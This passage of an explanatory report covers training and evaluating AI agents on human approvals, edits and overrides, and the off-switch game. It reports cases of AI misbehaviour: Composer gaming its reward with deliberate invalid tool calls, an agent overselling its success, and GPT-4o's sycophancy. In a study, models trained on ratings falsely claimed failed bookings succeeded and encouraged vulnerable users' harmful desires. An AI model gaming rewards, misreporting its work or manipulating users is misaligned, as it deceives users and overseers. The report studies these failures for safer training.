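
Based on these two figures, a user's approval seems to be weak evidence that a command is safe. If 1% of commands are dangerous, and users approve 86.4% of those and 97% of the safe ones, an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.9%.

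Users' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people about permissions; 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so approving a deletion is probably more informative than approving a file read. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

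#### Disagreement after the work is done

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Anyone who studied only permission prompts would miss most of this disagreement.

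Users eventually committed 59% of the code that agents wrote, meaning they saved it to the project's history. They kept 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 56% where the person and the agent shared the writing. But the committed code was less secure when the agent wrote nearly all of it. A scanning program found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in those sessions, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared and 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves.

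Baumann and colleagues note that users may have kept more code because it suited them better or because they checked it less. The sessions also involved different people and projects, so the comparison doesn't prove that lax checking caused the vulnerabilities. It does show that a high acceptance rate can coincide with worse code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites interviews in which developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes relied on passing tests.

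### Cursor's training on live reactions

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains it on programmers' responses.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

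0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training makes high-reward suggestions more likely and low-reward suggestions less likely. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because users of an older version were reacting to suggestions that the new one might not make. Cursor therefore releases a version to users, collects their reactions and updates the model again, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

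The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If an earlier model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, so most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions people would have rejected. Fewer distractions are a benefit, but these figures don't measure whether the code improved.

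The simple reward also doesn't depend on why people accept or reject a suggestion. Suppose a suggestion adds an unfamiliar security check, and only 20% of programmers accept it. It earns −0.05 on average, so training would remove such suggestions, much as suppression bias removes a difficult treatment. If 60% accept a neat line with a subtle bug, that suggestion earns 0.35 on average, so training would reinforce it.

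GitHub originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, but its *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to also count how many of the accepted characters users kept. An early version trained by reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions padded with comments, so the team added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has also trained on interaction data from individual plans, including the outputs users accept or modify, unless they opt out.

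#### From suggestions to a coding agent

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, described a similar process for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. The team turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison with randomly assigned users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These changes are small, and the team gives no margins of error.

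The team also found two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing the job better. Cursor had originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, a valid attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores zero. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

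Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking and start editing. The team noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward. The same kind of loophole lets the delivery robot avoid every intervention by parking in a corridor.

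Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people need the work done, and that each one becomes a bug report. The argument is good for failures that users run into, but the team noticed the excess of questions through its own monitoring, and users can't report a security hole that nobody has discovered. The faulty edit would even count as a success, because it stays in the code.

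A later version, Composer 2.5, was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, Cursor removes a feature from working software, asks the model to rebuild it, and uses the software's tests as the reward. Tests can catch bugs that a busy programmer would miss, but they cover only what someone thought to test, and Cursor found reward hacking here too.

### Learning from edits

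An edit, like a doctor's change to a recommended dose, shows what the user wanted instead. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from one. Suppose an assistant drafts a long, stiff email for a user who likes short, friendly ones, and the user only has time to shorten it. A developer could

- train the model to write the edited version, which is short but still stiff;
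- make a preference pair that ranks the edited version above the draft, which shows the direction of the improvement without treating the result as ideal;
- treat the amount of editing as a cost and train the model to reduce it.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods with a language model as the user. "Thorough" users fixed everything they disliked, while "partial" users fixed a random selection. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit the trained model's output, relative to its length, so lower is better.

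| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Copying the edited text hardly helped with summaries when the edits were partial, which is consistent with the model also copying the faults users had left in. Training on preference pairs worked well for emails, but when the edits were thorough, it made summaries worse than no training did. Combining the two methods worked much better for summaries. Misra and colleagues also kept several trained models and chose between them based on how much editing their outputs needed in live use. This approach wasn't the best in any of the four tests, but its largest gap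 from the best method was smaller than any other method's.

Their theory assumes that edits tend to move the text towards the ideal response. This is reasonable for matching a user's taste in emails, but less so for code, where the user may be wrong. The amount of editing is also a poor guide to how serious an error was. Inserting a missing "not" in a contract changes one word, while making a greeting friendlier might change five.

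Other systems try to describe the preference behind an edit. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) infers users' preferences from their edits and applies them to later drafts, though its main tests again used GPT-4 to simulate the user. *DoubleAgents* (2025), which helps people coordinate events by email, takes a more cautious approach. Its instructions tell the model to learn from email edits only if they concern format or style, and not to guess the user's motives. For example, it would learn from a change of "Best regards" to "Thanks" but not from a corrected date.

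This is a sensible way to avoid the imitation gap, since the user may have changed the date because of a phone call that the model has no record of. But it also prevents the system from learning from edits to content that reflect a lasting preference. *Promptile* (2026) instead takes account of the situation. It suggests reusable pieces of users' old prompts, and if a user often rejects a piece in one kind of situation, it suggests that piece less in similar ones.

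### How a ChatGPT update became sycophantic

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later. The company's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

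OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score each answer on criteria such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably contributed to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

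A moderate change in the balance between the main signal and users' ratings can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a user plans to quit a job in anger. With invented numbers, a frank answer might score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Score of frank answer | Score of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
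| 10% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer wins once the ratings make up more than 43% of the total. Below that share, the developer might see little wrong with adding more ratings.

#### Why the tests did not stop it

Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

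The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts ratings will show an improvement. Software that learns to copy radiologists' errors will likewise pass a test that compares its output with more of their judgments.

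OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

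OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Experiments that train models on approval alone give clearer evidence that ratings can have this effect.

### Models trained to win approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users, and in most settings the same Llama model filled that role. The model being trained had already gone through safety training and almost always behaved well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

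In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip or continued without acknowledging the error. A real traveller might discover the lie at the airport, long after giving the rating.

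In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs, and rated it highly when it encouraged them. Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of users so that most gave sensible ratings and only a few rewarded encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged only them. Testers could easily miss this behaviour, because a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none with a vulnerable user.

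These users were artificial, and the researchers had described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people give less obvious clues. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how common this would be in a real product.

Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

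### Faults that users cannot see

The false booking, the vulnerable code and the approved dangerous command have the same basic cause. Suppose users accept every output in which they notice no fault. Then

acceptance rate = 1 − share of outputs with a fault × share of those faults that users notice.

Training on acceptances raises the acceptance rate. It can do this by reducing either the share of outputs that have a fault or the share of faults that users notice, and the reward does not favour the first over the second.

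| | Outputs with a fault | Faults that users notice | Outputs accepted | Faulty outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 of 100 | 80% | 84 | 4 |
| Agent B | 40 of 100 | 20% | 92 | 32 |

Agent B would win a comparison based on acceptance, although it makes twice as many mistakes and leaves users with eight times as many faulty outputs.

Permission prompts would be an especially bad source of rewards. Paid testers approved 86.4% of the planted dangerous commands, so under the simple reward for Cursor Tab, such a command would receive about 0.61 on average. That is only slightly less than the 0.72 for an ordinary command, which users approve 97% of the time.

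Baumann and colleagues report a 2026 analysis by the research organization Transluce, which found that real coding agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. The analysis did not measure whether training on approval had caused the overselling.

Flattery is a little different, because the user sees it and likes it. The harm comes later, when someone has quit a job or stopped taking advice from friends. Waiting longer before recording the user's reaction would help in these cases, and also with the false booking if the user comes back to complain. It would help less with code, since a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years.

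## Checks to make before training or testing an agent on overrides

A developer with a log of overrides should ask five questions before using it. The order matters because a "no" to an early question can make a later one hard to answer. For example, if the log doesn't record why a person overrode a recommendation, it is hard to tell whether the agent could have seen what the person saw. Few logs will pass every check, but most failures can be fixed.

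| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the reason for the override known? | Don't turn the override into a preference pair |
| 2. Can the agent see what the person saw? | Record the missing fact, or have the agent ask for it or leave the decision to the person |
| 3. Is there an outcome that the person did not produce? | Audit a random sample or get a second opinion |
| 4. Do groups with equal outcomes have equal override rates? | Look for the cause before training |
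| 5. Did people consider the recommendations they accepted? | Leave the acceptances out of the training data |

### Is the reason known?

The simplest method is to ask people for a reason when they override, then check a random sample of the answers against the case files. Reasons that someone else can verify are the most useful. One hospital network found a broken alert rule through the reason "The patient already takes carvedilol," but learned nothing from "Physician Approved Override."

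Asking people why they overrode a recommendation can mislead a developer even when they answer honestly, because they may decide first and find a reason afterwards. A developer can test a stated reason by looking at similar cases where it doesn't apply. If librarians say they waive late fees because of hospital stays, but waive them just as often for similar borrowers who weren't in hospital, the stays are probably not the real reason.

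### Can the agent see what the person saw?

The developer can list the facts that people give as reasons for their overrides and check whether each one was in the agent's inputs when it made the recommendation. Testing whether a model can predict the overrides from the recorded data does not replace this check, because the model may predict them fairly well from something that is only correlated with the real reason.

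Statisticians call the missing fact a hidden confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines it as an unobserved variable that influences several observed ones and creates spurious correlations between them. When one of the observed variables is a person's group, an agent trained on the record can learn a prejudice that no one in the record had.

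Suppose a library serves two districts, and librarians waive the late fee when a jammed return box caused the delay. Jams cause 60% of late returns in district A, where the boxes are old, and 20% in district B. The library's software recommends charging everyone who returns an item late, and its data include the district but not whether a box jammed. A developer trains the software on the librarians' decisions, so that it recommends whichever decision librarians make more often in each district.

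| Per 100 late returns | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Box jammed, so the fee should be waived | 60 | 20 |
| Fees that librarians waive | 60 | 20 |
| Fees that the trained software waives | 100 | 0 |
| Software's errors | 40 wrongly waived | 20 wrongly charged |

The librarians treated both districts alike and made no mistakes, but the software has learned a rule based on where people live. If it had learned the same pattern from harsh overrides in a bail court, it would recommend jailing everyone in group A, including the 40% who didn't need to be jailed.

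Ordinary training favors this. If the software ignored the district, it could do no better than charge everyone, which is right for 60% of all returns. Using the district raises that to 70%. Waiving fees at random, at the same rates as the librarians, would produce more errors, 48% in district A and 32% in district B. Deleting the district from the data won't help much if other facts, such as the branch a borrower uses, reveal it. The reliable solution is to record which boxes jammed.

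### Is there an outcome that the person did not produce?

For each outcome in the data, the developer should write down who or what determines it. Hospital visits in the Colorado child-protection trial pass this check, but services in Allegheny County fail it because the agency's own staff decided on them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case, in which a doctor expects a patient to do badly and withdraws treatment, which makes that outcome more likely. If the patient died, the data would seem to confirm the doctor's judgment.

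An independent outcome can still measure the wrong thing. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm used in programmes for patients with complex needs. The algorithm used the cost of care as a sign of need. Care for Black patients often cost less than care for white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm could rank a healthier white patient above a sicker Black one.

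#### Random audits and blind second opinions

If there is no suitable outcome, an expert can review a random sample of cases. Where mistakes do little harm, the organization can follow the recommendation in a few randomly chosen cases that people wanted to override, to see what happens. A court can't release defendants at random, but the near-random assignment of judges to cases allows a similar comparison.

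The sample has to be random because the cases that people remember or complain about are unusual. It should include acceptances, since a person who overrides everything will also override every bad recommendation. If the expert audits 100 overrides and finds that 60 were right, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%.

Auditors may go along with the first person's decision if they know it, so a blind second opinion hides both that decision and the recommendation. The first person can also record an opinion before seeing any advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, show why this is useful. They reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their answer. People's first predictions were more accurate than the algorithm's 36% of the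 time. In about a third of those cases, they made their prediction worse after seeing the estimate, so a log of only their final answers would have lost some of what they knew.

Even a person's first opinion may not be fully independent of the algorithm. In Noti and Chen's experiment, with 1,096 online participants, some people saw the algorithm's estimate after each prediction and others never did. The distribution of initial predictions was much closer to the algorithm's in the first group, presumably because they had learned from its earlier estimates. A doctor who has used a system for a year may therefore make judgments somewhat like the system's even when it is switched off.

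A second expert who reads only the file can't see what the first person saw in the room. If the two disagree, the first person may have had private information rather than made a mistake.

### Do overrides differ between groups with equal outcomes?

When outcomes are known for everyone, a developer can compare people who got the same recommendation and later had the same outcome. If librarians waived fees for half of the punctual borrowers in one group and a fifth of those in another, something other than punctuality influenced the librarians. The cause may be prejudice, a jammed return box or, as in Kentucky, differences between offices.

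Because of selective labels, a developer studying bail decisions can compare only the defendants whom judges released against advice. If those from one group get into trouble much less often than those from other groups, judges may have set a stricter standard for that group.

This version of the check can raise a false alarm. Suppose a judge releases everyone with a risk below 20%. If the released defendants in group A mostly have a risk of 5% and those in group B a risk of 15%, group A will get into less trouble even though the judge used the same standard for both. To find out whether the standards differ, the developer has to compare the riskiest people released in each group, but there may be too few of them to tell.

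### Did people consider what they accepted?

A developer can test this directly by inserting recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many people override. Anthropic did this with dangerous commands, and other researchers did it with mammograms.

The share of planted errors a reviewer accepts shows how much weight their acceptances deserve. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, and two reviewers each accept 95% of the right ones. The first accepts 20% of planted errors, so her acceptance lowers the chance that a recommendation is wrong from 10% to about 2%. The second accepts 90% of planted errors, so his acceptance lowers it only to 9.5% and is hardly worth keeping as training data.

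How often a developer plants errors affects what share of them reviewers catch. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on visual search, including airport screening and mammography, in which people missed more targets when targets made up 10% or less of what they saw. If a developer plants an error in every fifth recommendation, reviewers may catch a far larger share than they would in normal work, where perhaps one recommendation in 100 is wrong. But at one error in 100, the developer would need 5,000 recommendations to get 50 tests.

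Planted errors should also be as hard to spot as real ones, and someone has to stop them before they reach a patient or a live system. Staff who know about the test may start rejecting good recommendations, so the developer should count those rejections too.

### Copying experts only where they agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to learn from expert decisions without knowing the reason for each one. Their method copies the experts when nearly all of them would decide the same way, and learns from outcomes otherwise.

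Usually only one expert handles each case, so nobody can simply count how many agree. The method estimates agreement instead:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded facts, and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%.
2. Calculate how each of those predictions would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. Drop the case if the prediction depends on only one or a few experts, who may have a habit that the others don't share.
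3. Train the final model on the experts' decisions in the remaining cases, and on recorded outcomes in all the others.

Suppose many hotline workers handled 100 calls about families with a certain kind of history, and they investigated 97 of them. The final model learns to prioritize such calls, even if few of the children later entered foster care. If the workers had investigated only 60, the model would learn from the foster-care outcomes instead.

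The 95% threshold mostly excludes decisions that depend on hidden facts. In the library example, the district never predicts the librarians' decision with more than 80% certainty, so the method would not copy their waivers. But this also means the model can't learn from people's private information. The method does help with selective labels, because it can use the experts' decisions for cases they consistently turn away, which have no outcomes.

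#### Results

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested the method using real emergency patient records and 20 simulated experts. Patients needed priority if they would be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or had severe pain, but the recorded outcome covered only admission. The table shows how well each model identified the patients who needed priority, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

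| What the simulated experts do | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about younger patients without severe pain who need admission | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Turn away 72% of those patients | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Half of the experts turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
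| All experts turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method could extract useful knowledge from experts who were badly wrong about some patients, but it failed when all of them shared an absolute prejudice. When experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority, their decisions are not predictable enough to pass the threshold, but when they turn away every woman, their decisions are perfectly consistent and the model copies them. It's impossible to tell from the decisions alone whether experts agree because they share knowledge or a prejudice. Giving more weight to capable clinicians has the same weakness.

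One warning sign, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest, is a large change in how often the model selects each group once it includes the experts' decisions. The gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points in the last row, but it also shifted by 19 points in the row above, where the method did slightly better than using outcomes alone. A shift is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of bias.

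A further test of the method used 46,544 calls to Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline from 2010 to 2014. The combined model predicted foster care about as well as a model trained only on foster care, and it gave high scores to considerably more families that received services or had allegations confirmed by investigators. About half of the highest-scoring calls involved a Black child under either model, so there was no sign that the method had added racial bias.

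The improvement is encouraging, but the extra outcomes were again decisions by the agency's own staff. The calls also date from before the county had a risk score. In a log of responses to recommendations, experts may agree only because they all accepted the same advice. The method is therefore safer with decisions that people made before the system arrived, or with opinions they gave without seeing its recommendations.

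### How much an override is worth

An agent may have to respond to an override without knowing whether the override is right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot aims to benefit the person but is uncertain how good its planned action would be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow or stop it.

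Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, and stopping is worth 0. Acting alone is worth 2 on average. If the person always knows which it is, deferring is worth 5, because the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth

0.5 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × 6 × p = 5 − 8p.

This is more than 2 only if p is below 3/8. Deferring is worth 3 if the person is wrong a quarter of the time, but only 1 if the person flips a coin, in which case the robot would do better to act alone.

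With the same numbers, how much the robot should learn from being stopped depends on p, the probability that the person is wrong. If p is 1/4, the action now has a 75% chance of being bad, and its estimated value falls from 2 to −2. If p is 3/8, the value falls to 0. If p is 1/2, the person is in effect flipping a coin, and the value stays at 2. Naive learning amounts to assuming that p is zero, so it would lower the value to −6 every time.

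The threshold also depends on how sure the robot is. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less than about 6% of the time. That is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. But an overconfident robot will ignore people it should listen to, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it will be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when people are imperfect, a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

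A single p is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people as making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also give the example of a car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is driving to preschool.

#### Learning from many orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns a person's preferences from a series of orders. They prove that a robot making the best use of all the orders so far does at least as well as one that always obeys. It does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes, because the other orders can reveal that one order doesn't fit the person's preferences.

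This guarantee requires a correct model of what the person might care about. If something is missing from the model, the robot can mistake sensible orders for errors and do worse than if it had obeyed. For example, software with no record of jammed boxes could wrongly infer that the librarians are careless. In simulations, including irrelevant factors did much less harm than leaving out relevant ones.

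Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect the problem. It obeys the first 10 orders and checks, for each one, whether any set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. If there is often no such set, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when factors were missing, and just as well when none were. A developer could run a similar test on a log to look for overrides that depend on unrecorded facts.

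#### When the person lacks the agent's information

So far, the person has known everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an agent has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is old or new. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

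| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks permission without saying which code it has, a sensible user refuses on version 1, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2, for an overall value of 1. The agent can get 1.75 by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. It could get 2 by always telling the user which code it has and letting the user decide.

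A user on version 1 who refuses old code makes the wrong decision, even though it is the best one given the available facts. Training on that refusal would teach the agent not to run code that works. The log therefore needs to record both what the agent showed the user and what the user knew.

### Learning to defer

An agent can learn when to leave a case to people instead of copying their decisions. This approach, called learning to defer, uses the record to find where people are reliable. The agent decides some cases and passes the rest to people without a recommendation.

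In the library example, the software is wrong about 40% of late returns in district A and 20% in district B. Suppose the librarians are wrong 5% of the time, and the library treats interrupting a librarian as being as bad as a 25% chance of a mistake. Deferring to a librarian is then as bad as a 30% chance of a mistake, so the software should defer on cases from district A and decide those from district B itself. If an interruption were only as bad as a 10% chance of a mistake, the total would be 15%, and the software should defer in both districts.

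*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) applies this idea to antibiotics. The model gets a reward for each treatment decision, and when it defers, it gets

reward for deferring = reward for the doctor's choice + bonus.

A larger bonus makes the model defer more often. As it deferred more, its advantage over doctors on the remaining cases grew, which suggests that those were the cases where doctors were most likely to make a mistake.

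Most override logs record only the result of the action someone took. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) develops methods for learning from such records when to defer to a person, and *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) allows for past decisions that depended on unrecorded facts. The second method suits overrides based on private information, because the person can still use that information when the agent defers.

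Deferring is less useful when the person and the agent each have only part of the information needed. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a task where the machine has one fact, the person has another, and the correct answer depends on both. Even always choosing the better of their two answers would sometimes give a wrong one. The library software would do better to ask whether the box had jammed and combine the reply with the borrower's record.

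Learning to defer also usually assumes that the person's accuracy stays the same, as *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) points out. Pesenti and colleagues tested this assumption. They trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. People who get the deferred cases may therefore see a very different mix of cases than usual.

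To test whether the mix of deferred cases affects people's accuracy, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more even mix. The researchers suspect that participants expected a balance and began to doubt their correct answers when the same answer kept coming up. Radiologists may behave differently, but a developer should measure people's accuracy on the cases the agent passes to them.

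### Testing a new agent on old records

A perfect agent can do badly on a test that scores how often it agrees with past overrides, as with the library's 100 waived fees. If a decision has two options, people were right in 80% of cases, and the agent agrees with them in 90%, its accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if people were right every time it disagreed, to 90%, if they were wrong every time it disagreed.

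If a developer tests an agent on the same kind of record used to train it, the test also won't reveal any fault that the training and test records share, as happened with the sycophantic ChatGPT update. A smaller set of cases with audited answers would be a better test.

#### How people respond to a different system

Audited cases show how good the agent's recommendations are, but not how people will respond to them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) explain in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that the response to a recommendation depends on the whole system behind it. A manager will treat "hire" differently if the algorithm recommends every applicant than if it recommends only a few.

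In Noti and Chen's experiment, for example, participants who saw the algorithm's estimate after every prediction accepted it 31% of the time. Participants who saw the same algorithm's estimates for only a random selection of cases accepted 68% of them, so a log from the first group would have been a very poor guide to the second group's behavior.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested different recommendations in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Participants knew which job each invented applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good hires, but sales and communications applicants were harder to judge. One version of the algorithm gave the advice most likely to be right for all applicants of a given personality type. Another gave the advice most likely to be right for the sales and communications applicants of that type, since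 people needed no help with engineering applicants.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best for all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best for sales and communications | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The two versions gave different advice for only one of the five personality types. People did better with the second version, even though they overrode it more often and following it blindly would have been no more accurate than following the first. They often used what they knew to overrule its bad advice about engineers.

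A log from the first version could not have predicted this, because it contained no responses to the second version's changed advice. A developer who replayed the old cases and assumed that people would accept every recommendation would have chosen the worse system. The game was much simpler than real hiring, and participants had a chart showing how job and personality determined who was a good hire. Even so, the result shows why a developer should also run a live trial that randomly assigns people the new agent or the old one and compares the results of their final decisions.
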